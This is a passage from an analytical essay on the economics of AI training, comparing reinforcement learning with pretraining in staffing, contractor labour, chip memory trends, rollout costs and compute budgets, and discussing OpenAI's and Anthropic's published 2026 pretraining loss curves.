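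A large RL staff therefore isn't proof that RL needs one. A company may put more people on RL because extra people are useful there, and keep its pretraining group small because a larger one would work less well. Which stage needs more people can also depend on how many fields the developer wants the model to handle. For example, with invented numbers, if pretraining took 150 people and RL took a core of 40 plus 10 for each field, RL would need 70 people for three fields and 190 for fifteen.

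RL has become harder for outsiders to afford. The Tülu essay called post-training extremely hard, but far more approachable than pretraining for smaller laboratories. By November 2026, Lambert thought that complete, frontier-level post-training was "rapidly becoming less accessible", much as pretraining had looked at the start of 2023. He thinks funding and commitment could solve this.

His explanation is mostly about compute. Rollouts now last for hours, models do much of the grading, and OpenAI has estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. These compute requirements can shut out a small group even if it has enough engineers. Compute was also the main bottleneck in the Tülu project, followed by a shortage of people willing to persist with tedious data experiments.

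### Contractors and suppliers

Most headcounts leave out people who work on RL but aren't employed by the developer. This outside workforce is far larger now than when OpenAI hired its 40 contractors, and we can roughly estimate its size from the payments made to it.

At an average of $100 an hour, which is a guess, the $410 million that Mercor paid its contractors in the first half of 2026 would buy 4.1 million hours. A person working 40 hours a week for 26 weeks works 1,040 hours, so the payments would cover

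4.1 million ÷ 1,040 ≈ 3,900 full-time workers

At $50 an hour the figure would be about 7,900, and at the $400 that recruiters advertise for lawyers it would be about 1,000. The actual number of contractors is probably higher, since many likely work part-time. Even the lowest estimate is five times the size of Bourgeaud's pretraining group, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Mercor serves many developers and not all of its contractors make RL tasks.

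The companies that specialise in environments add fewer people. SemiAnalysis counted about 35 of them. Even with 20 employees each, they would employ only about 700 people, not counting the programmers some of them hire overseas.

Pretraining depends on far more outside labour than reinforcement learning does, because other people wrote the training text. But developers mostly didn't commission that text, and they don't have to replace it for each new model.

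No public dataset compares staffing by stage, so any conclusion about team size is tentative. RL requires a wider range of skills than pretraining and probably more paid outside labour. It plausibly also needs more in-house engineers when a developer trains on many fields at once, but the published headcounts don't support this as a general rule. For a single field with answers that a program can check, RL probably doesn't need more in-house engineers than pretraining.

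### How much of the work AI agents do

AI agents could change how many people each stage needs. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures, one of which is the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic's own figure was 26% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Claude could reach a 26% share of the work without replacing any researchers. If people still do as much work as before and Claude's is extra, the total is about 1.35 times as large (1 ÷ 0.74). If the total is unchanged, people are doing about a quarter less. Work that Claude leads may also need people to choose the goal and check the result.

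Measures of code give larger numbers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in the amount of code per engineer, but adds that this overstates the gain in productivity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the paper also imagines 100-person companies doing the work of 100,000-person organisations, which would be a thousandfold gain per person, with people still setting the direction of research.

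A simple calculation shows why. If writing code takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Even instant code would only double the engineer's speed. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made the same point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. A model may write far more code than a person, but researchers are still held back by the parts of the job where its judgement is weak or it can't check its own work.

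Outside evidence also points to a gain well short of eightfold. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, reviewing staffing data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

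Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's contribution below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments, and he uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour, counting both people and AI. If compute also doubled, twice the labour would be enough. Tadepalli's objection therefore matters for staffing, because the same acceleration could come from a much smaller increase in AI labour.

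These estimates cover the whole company. In an interview published as *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Denain of Epoch AI said he didn't consider the laboratories' published measures strong evidence that AI was about to automate the researcher's job completely. He was most struck by OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex. Researchers' spending on it was doubling every month, but he thought part of the rise could come from researchers switching from ChatGPT.

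AI may save more labour in RL than in pretraining, because so much of RL's extra work is writing software, tests and graders. Xiaomi's agents already produce thousands of coding tasks. Suppose RL starts with 150 people who spend 70% of their time on such work, and pretraining with 100 who spend 40%. If AI made this work eight times as fast, RL would need about 58 people for the same output and pretraining about 65.

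The shares in that example are invented, and pretraining also has plenty of routine work. Bourgeaud says his group spends much of its day running and watching experiments and collecting the results, and he expects agents to take over more of this work. In RL, people would still have to check the tasks agents produce. If checking takes longer as the tasks become harder, it could use up much of the time faster coding saves.

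## Whether trends in chips and budgets favour reinforcement learning

Pretraining mostly needs fast arithmetic, while generating rollouts mostly needs fast memory, because a chip has to reread the model's weights and each rollout's cache for every new token. A new generation of chips can therefore reduce the cost of one stage more than the other.

### Arithmetic speed and memory

For years, the trend favoured pretraining. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared 47 chips and found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) doubled every four years. At those rates, a chip ten years newer does 20 times as much arithmetic per second but reads memory less than six times as fast, so generating text leaves more of its arithmetic capacity idle.

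More recent figures suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the total arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips grows 3.4-fold each year and their total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold. Most of that growth comes from companies installing more chips, but bandwidth per unit of arithmetic is also rising by about 20% a year.

Li (2026) introduced an index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that rates chips for inference by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity for running AI agents, measured by that index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

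The earlier chip-time formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on RL. If generation improved 4.6-fold while arithmetic improved 2.6-fold, generation utilisation would rise from the assumed 5% to 8.8%. A rollout token would then take 2.8 times as much chip time as a pretraining token, down from 4 times. A second year of the same improvements would lower the ratio to 2.2.

But better memory can reduce RL's chip time per token, relative to pretraining, by at most a factor of 2.4. Even if generation ran as efficiently as training, a rollout token would still take 10 FLOPs per parameter, compared with 6 for a pretraining token. That is 1.7 times as much chip time, down from the central estimate of 4 times.

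### Why larger groups of chips help

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so several chips split its weights and exchange results over very fast links. Nvidia's older servers link eight chips this way, and its newer racks link 72.

Epoch AI uses Kimi K2.6 as an example, an open model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. Generating one more token for each of many rollouts requires reading nearly all of those weights, plus about 3.3 GB of cache for each rollout that is 100,000 tokens long. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 TB per second, so it reads the weights in 0.87 milliseconds.

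The same figures give an upper limit on generation speed for rollouts of that length:

| | Server with 8 H100 chips | Rack with 72 GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per chip | 3.35 TB per second | 8 TB per second |
| Rollouts in progress | 42 | 1,000 |
| Data read for each new token | 0.64 TB | 3.8 TB |
| Maximum tokens per second per chip | 220 | 2,100 |

The server can hold at most 42 rollouts because the weights fill most of its 640 GB of memory. A GB200 chip reads memory only 2.4 times as fast as an H100, but its limit is nearly ten times as high, mostly because many more rollouts share one set of weights.

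Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI calibrated its model against 111 measured runs on Nvidia chips and found that the runs reached about 30% of peak bandwidth.

Software can also reduce how much data chips read from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the chips read the large model's weights once for all of them. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed when memory is the bottleneck. In RL, the small model's predictions have to keep matching those of a large model that changes at every update.

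### Nvidia, Google and Huawei

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 20.7 TB of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia rates its arithmetic as five times faster than its predecessor's for inference and 3.5 times for training, so the new rack helps generation more than training.

Nvidia's throughput claims are much larger. The company says that a rack of 72 GB300 chips produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as an eight-chip H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times as many on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The larger figure for Kimi K3 makes sense because its weights would take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each, and the H200 server has only about 1.1 TB of memory.

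Nvidia also claims up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin than for GB300. These comparisons use a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays realistic coding sessions, which resemble agentic rollouts. But the 30-fold figure applies when each user receives 160 tokens per second. Serving users that fast means running fewer requests at once, and the newer rack has its greatest advantage under those conditions. Total output usually matters more in RL than the speed of any one rollout, so the gain for RL should be smaller.

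Some new hardware is designed specifically for generation. Nvidia now pairs Rubin chips with an accelerator called Groq 3 LPX, which keeps data in SRAM, a small but very fast on-chip memory. CPUs matter too, since they run the sandboxes. Nvidia reports that Prime Intellect, which offers RL as a service, measured 30% higher throughput for realistic RL sandboxes on Nvidia's Vera CPUs than on standard ones.

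Google's supply of TPU chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. It estimates that the combined computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled over the same period, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. These figures measure arithmetic speed, so they don't show how well TPUs generate rollouts.

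MiniMax claims that each Huawei Ascend 950DT chip generates 1,589 tokens per second with its M4 model, about as many as Nvidia's GB300 generates with rival models (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). Because the models differ, M4's design may account for some of the Huawei chip's speed.

Huawei's larger problem is that it makes too little compute, roughly 1/25 as much in total as Nvidia will produce, as Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. Cottier and Bye (2026) found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. A Chinese developer may be able to generate rollouts efficiently but still have far fewer chips to generate them with.

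### The memory shortage

Memory has become scarce just as developers want more of it. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

The memory shortage raises the cost of both pretraining and RL when a developer uses the same chips for both, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. RL's cost rises more than pretraining's when a developer buys chips specifically for generation, because the developer then pays for extra memory that pretraining wouldn't need. The shortage therefore offsets some of RL's advantage from newer hardware, but no public figures show how much.

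Developers can also design around it. MiniMax moved M4's cache out of high-bandwidth memory and onto solid-state drives, which are slower but much cheaper per gigabyte.

Reinforcement learning rollouts compete with customers for the same chips. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them at a fixed model size grows 3.4-fold. If that continues, each chip used for rollouts will cost the developer more in lost sales. Longer inputs also reduce capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million at 128,000. For long rollouts, capacity should fall less than this, because they can reuse most of their earlier input.

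RL does have the advantage that it can be postponed more easily than customers' requests. Anthropic has cut usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. A developer could generate rollouts in its quieter hours on chips that would otherwise sit idle.

### Rollouts from several sites

RL can also use chips in places that are poorly suited to pretraining. In pretraining, chips work on different parts of a batch, then combine their results before the next step. Suppose a developer splits a trillion-parameter model's training between two sites, with a 100-gigabit-per-second link between them. At 16 bits per parameter, each site has to send 2 TB to the other at every step, which takes 160 seconds. If the arithmetic takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94% of the time. Developers can reduce the delay by building faster links, which costs money, or by combining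 results less often, which can slow learning.

In RL, the training site would send the same 2 TB to the generating site, but the chips there could keep generating rollouts with the old weights during the 160-second transfer, which is short compared with Reflection AI's median rollout of 12 minutes. The generating site would send back much less data. At 8 bytes per token, even 110,000 rollouts of 30,000 tokens come to 26 GB, which the link could carry in about two seconds.

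Sending new weights over fast links takes even less time than Reflection AI's 12 seconds. Nvidia reports that the search company Perplexity updates trillion-parameter models in under two seconds. Perplexity runs its RL across hundreds of chips, with separate machines for training and generation.

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on rollouts generated by contributors' chips around the world. The model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits, so sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about eight and a half minutes. A delay that long is workable for asynchronous RL but would make ordinary pretraining impractical.

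Older chips are harder to use than distant ones. In the Kimi K2.6 example, an eight-chip H100 server could run only 42 long rollouts at a time, and a larger model might not fit. Different kinds of chips can also round numbers differently, which adds to the mismatch between the generating and training programs. Older chips are more useful for smaller models, including those that grade rollouts.

### Cheaper tokens and longer rollouts

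Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

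The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cost also fell faster for mathematics than for games.

Frontier RL doesn't get the full benefit of falling prices, because developers use their newest models to attempt tasks that older ones couldn't do. The cost of matching last year's model matters more for supporting work, such as grading rollouts. If a cheap model can grade as well as last year's best one, grading costs could fall nearly as fast as the benchmark prices. But a cheap model can also write text for pretraining, so pretraining could benefit too.

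*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured something closer to an ordinary price index, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, though other methods gave estimates from 29% to 59%. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

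This is consistent with the 13-fold estimate, because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers models at every level of quality.

For RL, the cost of a rollout is the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Mechanize's founders expected rollouts to become five times as long in a year. For a rollout that costs $1 today, that would mean:

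| Change in cost per token over a year | Cost at the same length | Cost at five times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 13-fold | $0.08 | $0.38 |
| Falls by 40% | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| No change | $1.00 | $5.00 |

The prices customers pay are only a stand-in for a developer's costs, since a developer pays for its own chips. But the table shows how longer rollouts can cancel a large fall in token prices. A pass/fail score still provides at most one bit per rollout, so each bit would become more expensive in the second and third rows.

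Evidence on the cost of whole tasks is weaker. Zhu couldn't establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen, but the data covered few of the cheapest models and relied on token counts from a single point in time. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, even though the price of a given level of performance on the science test had fallen considerably. Developers and customers have apparently spent much of the saving on more capable models and longer answers.

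### The catch-up and its limit

RL took relatively little compute to expand while it was small. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, increasing it 100-fold only roughly doubles the total. Dario Amodei called this early stage a "crossover point" in January 2025.

Once RL matches pretraining, it can't keep growing faster than the budget for long. Suppose pretraining stays at 100 units and RL starts at 1. RL grows tenfold every four months until it reaches the limit of a total budget that grows fourfold a year:

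| Month | RL compute | Total compute | Growth in RL over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 10-fold |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 10-fold |
| 12 | 304 | 404 | 3.0-fold |
| 16 | 541 | 641 | 1.8-fold |
| 20 | 918 | 1,018 | 1.7-fold |

Even though every additional chip goes to RL in this example, growth in RL compute soon slows to nearly the growth rate of the whole budget, 1.6-fold every four months. A tenfold increase then takes about 20 months instead of four. If each tenfold increase improves the model by the same amount, improvement from RL compute slows to a fifth of its earlier pace.

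Developers can postpone this by training several models from one base, or by taking compute from experiments, since final runs use only a minority of R&D compute. But these are one-time gains. Raising RL's share of a budget from 50% to 100%, for example, can only double RL's compute.

The budget may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A leading developer can outpace the industry only while it takes a growing share of the chips. If RL compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take 30 months.

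### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months. Growth in RL compute would then slow to about fourfold a year. The forecast relied partly on an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used 6 × 10^23 FLOPs of RL, which is probably about 50 times too high.

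That error has surprisingly little effect on the date of parity. At the assumed pace, going from 6 × 10^23 to 10^26 FLOPs would take 7 to 11 months. Starting from 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, the estimate for DeepSeek's first reasoning run, it would take 12 to 20 months. If we count from January 2025 and ignore growth in pretraining, parity moves from late 2025 to between January and September 2026.

By their own accounts, xAI and Cursor were using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining at around the predicted time, though Cursor counted all of its post-training. Others, such as DeepSeek and Reflection AI, probably stayed well below that level. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super used about 1.2 million rollouts of roughly 10,000 tokens each, less than a quarter as many rollouts as DeepSeek used for its first reasoning model.

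Anthropic's disclosure is also hard to reconcile with uninterrupted growth. A developer that started at DeepSeek's level in January 2025 and increased RL compute tenfold every four months would have passed 10^26 FLOPs around May 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that in total. Some of them came out before May, but it is still unlikely that RL compute for every new model kept growing at the early pace.

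One possible reason, Epoch AI wrote in September 2025, is that developers can't build RL environments fast enough. It also noted that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Developers were limiting pretraining while RL offered better returns, so they could still expand both once those returns fell.

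The developers that scaled RL hardest reached parity at roughly the forecast date, but parity didn't become the norm. No developer has published its RL compute for a series of models, so it isn't known whether growth then slowed to fourfold a year.

### Smaller or larger models

Growth in RL also affects which size of model is worth training. For a model with N active parameters, D pretraining tokens and R rollout tokens,

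training compute ≈ N × (6D + 10R)

so halving the active parameters lets a developer double both the text and the rollouts. Customers' requests become cheaper too. This favours smaller models, especially as rollouts get longer.

But a smaller model also fails more often. Here is an invented comparison, using the earlier formula for the information in a pass/fail score:

| Active parameters | Relative cost per rollout | Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per unit of cost |
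|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 1 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 20 billion | 0.5 | 4% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 20 billion | 0.5 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.16 |

If the smaller model passes 4% of the time, the two models get about the same amount of information for the same money. If it passes only 1% of the time, the larger model gets almost three times as much. On easy tasks, the smaller model would usually get more, since both would pass often enough.

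The experiments described earlier show the same trade-off. Tan and colleagues' second-largest model outperformed their largest one at first, and the best model size in chess rose with the budget. A developer with little compute or fairly easy tasks should therefore lean towards a smaller model, and one with a large budget and very hard tasks towards a larger one.

Mixture-of-experts designs partly avoid this problem. Extra experts add little arithmetic in either stage, but the generating chips must still store them and read them from memory. An eight-chip server limits how many experts a developer can add, and a 72-chip rack allows more. DeepSeek's V3 had 671 billion parameters in December 2024. Its V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

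## Pretraining gains in 2026 and what they mean for forecasts and rules

OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting text from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but they improved quickly in 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, disclosed this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the pretraining loss of 13 models. Anthropic replied with its own figures twelve days later. The two sets of figures are the best public evidence on how much pretraining and reinforcement learning have each contributed, but the companies disagree about how regulators and developers should use them.

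### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI tested all its models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4o was still at 0.904. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reached 0.761 and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

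Pachocki thinks of a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts better can compress the same file into fewer bits. GPT-4 needs 0.91 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.31 bits per token of OpenAI's code, and Astra needs 1.10, or 16% fewer.

OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70. There is little evidence for tying abilities to specific losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

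In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4o to Astra would have taken six and a half years. The ratio is uncertain because so few models came after February 2026, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

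### Why the curve bent

The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, which left it plenty of room to train larger models. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another very large run. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

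If gw is right, the recent slope is partly a catch-up and won't last. The average over the whole period from GPT-4 to Astra, including the slow years, is

(0.91 − 0.761) ÷ 3.7 years ≈ 0.04 a year

which is about twice the early rate and a quarter of the recent one.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

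Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. The loss per token is 0.91 if the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, but 1.01 if the new one cuts it into 90. Without a correction, the switch would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve look too flat. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

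Anthropic's data provide a partial check, since the company used its own text and software:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

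机器之心 describes this curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, but the change in the numbers it lists is much smaller than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at a rate of 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model, about twice as fast. This fits gw's account that OpenAI had a particular problem and fixed it better than it fits a sudden advance across the industry. It doesn't rule out an artefact in OpenAI's measurements.

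Neither company has published the compute used for each point, so outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

### Equal loss, different ability

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but that it misses everything RL adds. He compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index, which *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as a single scale built from many benchmarks.

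The method behind the index comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

for all the known results. A model can therefore get a place on the scale without having taken every test. Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the company's model documentation, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones.

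| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 (OpenAI's scale) | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 (OpenAI's scale) | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 (OpenAI's scale) | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 (OpenAI's scale) | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting code before post-training, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. Since the base models were roughly equal in quality, most of the 22 points must come from later changes, which include RL, any imitation of example answers, and the long reasoning o3 does before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that these changes arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Equal loss on one company's code also doesn't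 guarantee equal base models. Extra science text in pretraining, for instance, might raise benchmark scores without changing that loss.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which suggests that better pretraining helps when neither model has had much reasoning training.

Nobody can compare the two companies' models this way, because a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and one of 0.761 for Astra describe different texts in different units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone can create a large gap. If each token covers four bytes of text, Astra's 0.761 per token becomes

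0.761 ÷ (4 × ln 2) ≈ 0.27 bits per byte

Measuring loss in bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the score still depends on the text. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scores 0.20 bits per byte on one collection of private code and 0.40 on a collection of research papers.

### Magic's cheaper pretraining

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI company Magic, reports a large gain in pretraining methods. By its own measurements, Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the FLOPs, for roughly $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and got a lower loss than any public open base model. Magic estimates that reaching that loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

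To get these ratios, Magic trained models of several sizes, fitted a scaling law to their losses and read off the compute at which its own recipe would match each rival:

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 times | 31 times | 47 times |
| Research papers | 45 times | 41 times | 35 times |
| Worked mathematics | 127 times | 58 times | 15 times |

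The headline figure of "over tenfold" is lower than the table's 31-fold figure. Magic cites evidence that the newer Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, and dividing 31 by 2.5 gives about 12.

Magic removed test documents that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data, and had another company, Fireworks, confirm the rivals' results. But Magic chose the tests, and it tunes its data for programming and AI research at the expense of subjects such as local news and sport, so the ratios would probably be smaller for a broad mix of text. Magic attributes the gain to dozens of modest changes to the architecture, training procedure and choice of data, whose effects multiplied together. For example, twelve changes that each save 18% of the compute would give about a tenfold gain.

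The result covers only base models, so it doesn't show how Magic's model would perform after RL. But it does weaken one argument for RL, because if a developer can still cut the cost of pretraining tenfold, money may be better spent on pretraining than on another tenfold increase in rollouts.

### Whether better base models make RL more productive

A stronger base model could simply add its own gain to RL's, or it could also make RL work better. OpenAI's figures come close to a test:

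| | Little training in reasoning | o3's training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Loss of 0.876 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | No such model |

If the gains from the two stages added up, GPT-4.5 with o3's training would have scored about 159. A higher score would mean that each stage makes the other more productive, but OpenAI never released that model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but it came much later and with newer post-training, so it can't substitute for the unreleased model.

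In the chess experiments, more pretraining raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. The same might be true of language models when tasks are hard. If a better base model raises the pass rate on a task from 1% to 10%, each pass/fail score gives almost six times as much information. Raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% cuts that information by the same factor. A developer therefore benefits only if it has hard enough tasks, and a better base model makes some of its existing tasks too easy to provide much information.

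According to Raschka, pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and post-training makes it accessible. Developers can still replace some of one stage with more of the other, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. A company can reach a given level of ability with a weaker base model and more RL, but a better base model can still make the next round of RL more worthwhile.

Recent Claude models show that pretraining and RL both still contribute. An unreleased model from August 2026 had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.238 and 0.237) but scored lower on Anthropic's index (175.8 and 179.4). The unreleased model from November had a lower loss, 0.225, and scored 186.3. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much RL each model received.

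### What this means for forecasts

AI progress sped up in 2024 and 2025, though a forecaster who followed only OpenAI's loss would have expected it to be slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In a related Epoch AI study, only one of four measures showed no acceleration. It tested coding with tight limits on attempts and no outside tools, which RL hadn't focused on.

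The opposite error is possible now, because loss has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026, but capability indices haven't sped up nearly as much. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For example, longer reasoning may have raised the indices while loss was flat, and better base models may then have produced part of the gains, so that the total rose fairly evenly. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

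Even for loss alone, the choice of trend makes an enormous difference. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026, the three rates above give:

| Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 17 months | 28 months |
| 0.04 (average since GPT-4) | 9 months | 15 months |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 2.5 months | 4 months |

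None of these lines can continue forever, because loss has a floor, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where it is.

Industry-wide trends can also mislead when companies speed up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), an ongoing page of comments begun in 2024, breaks the public index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI went from 5 points a year to 10 and Anthropic later went from 6 to 12, the leading score would rise by 5 or 6 points a year, then 10, then 12. Someone who counted two doublings at the frontier would expect it to end up rising by at least 20 points a year.

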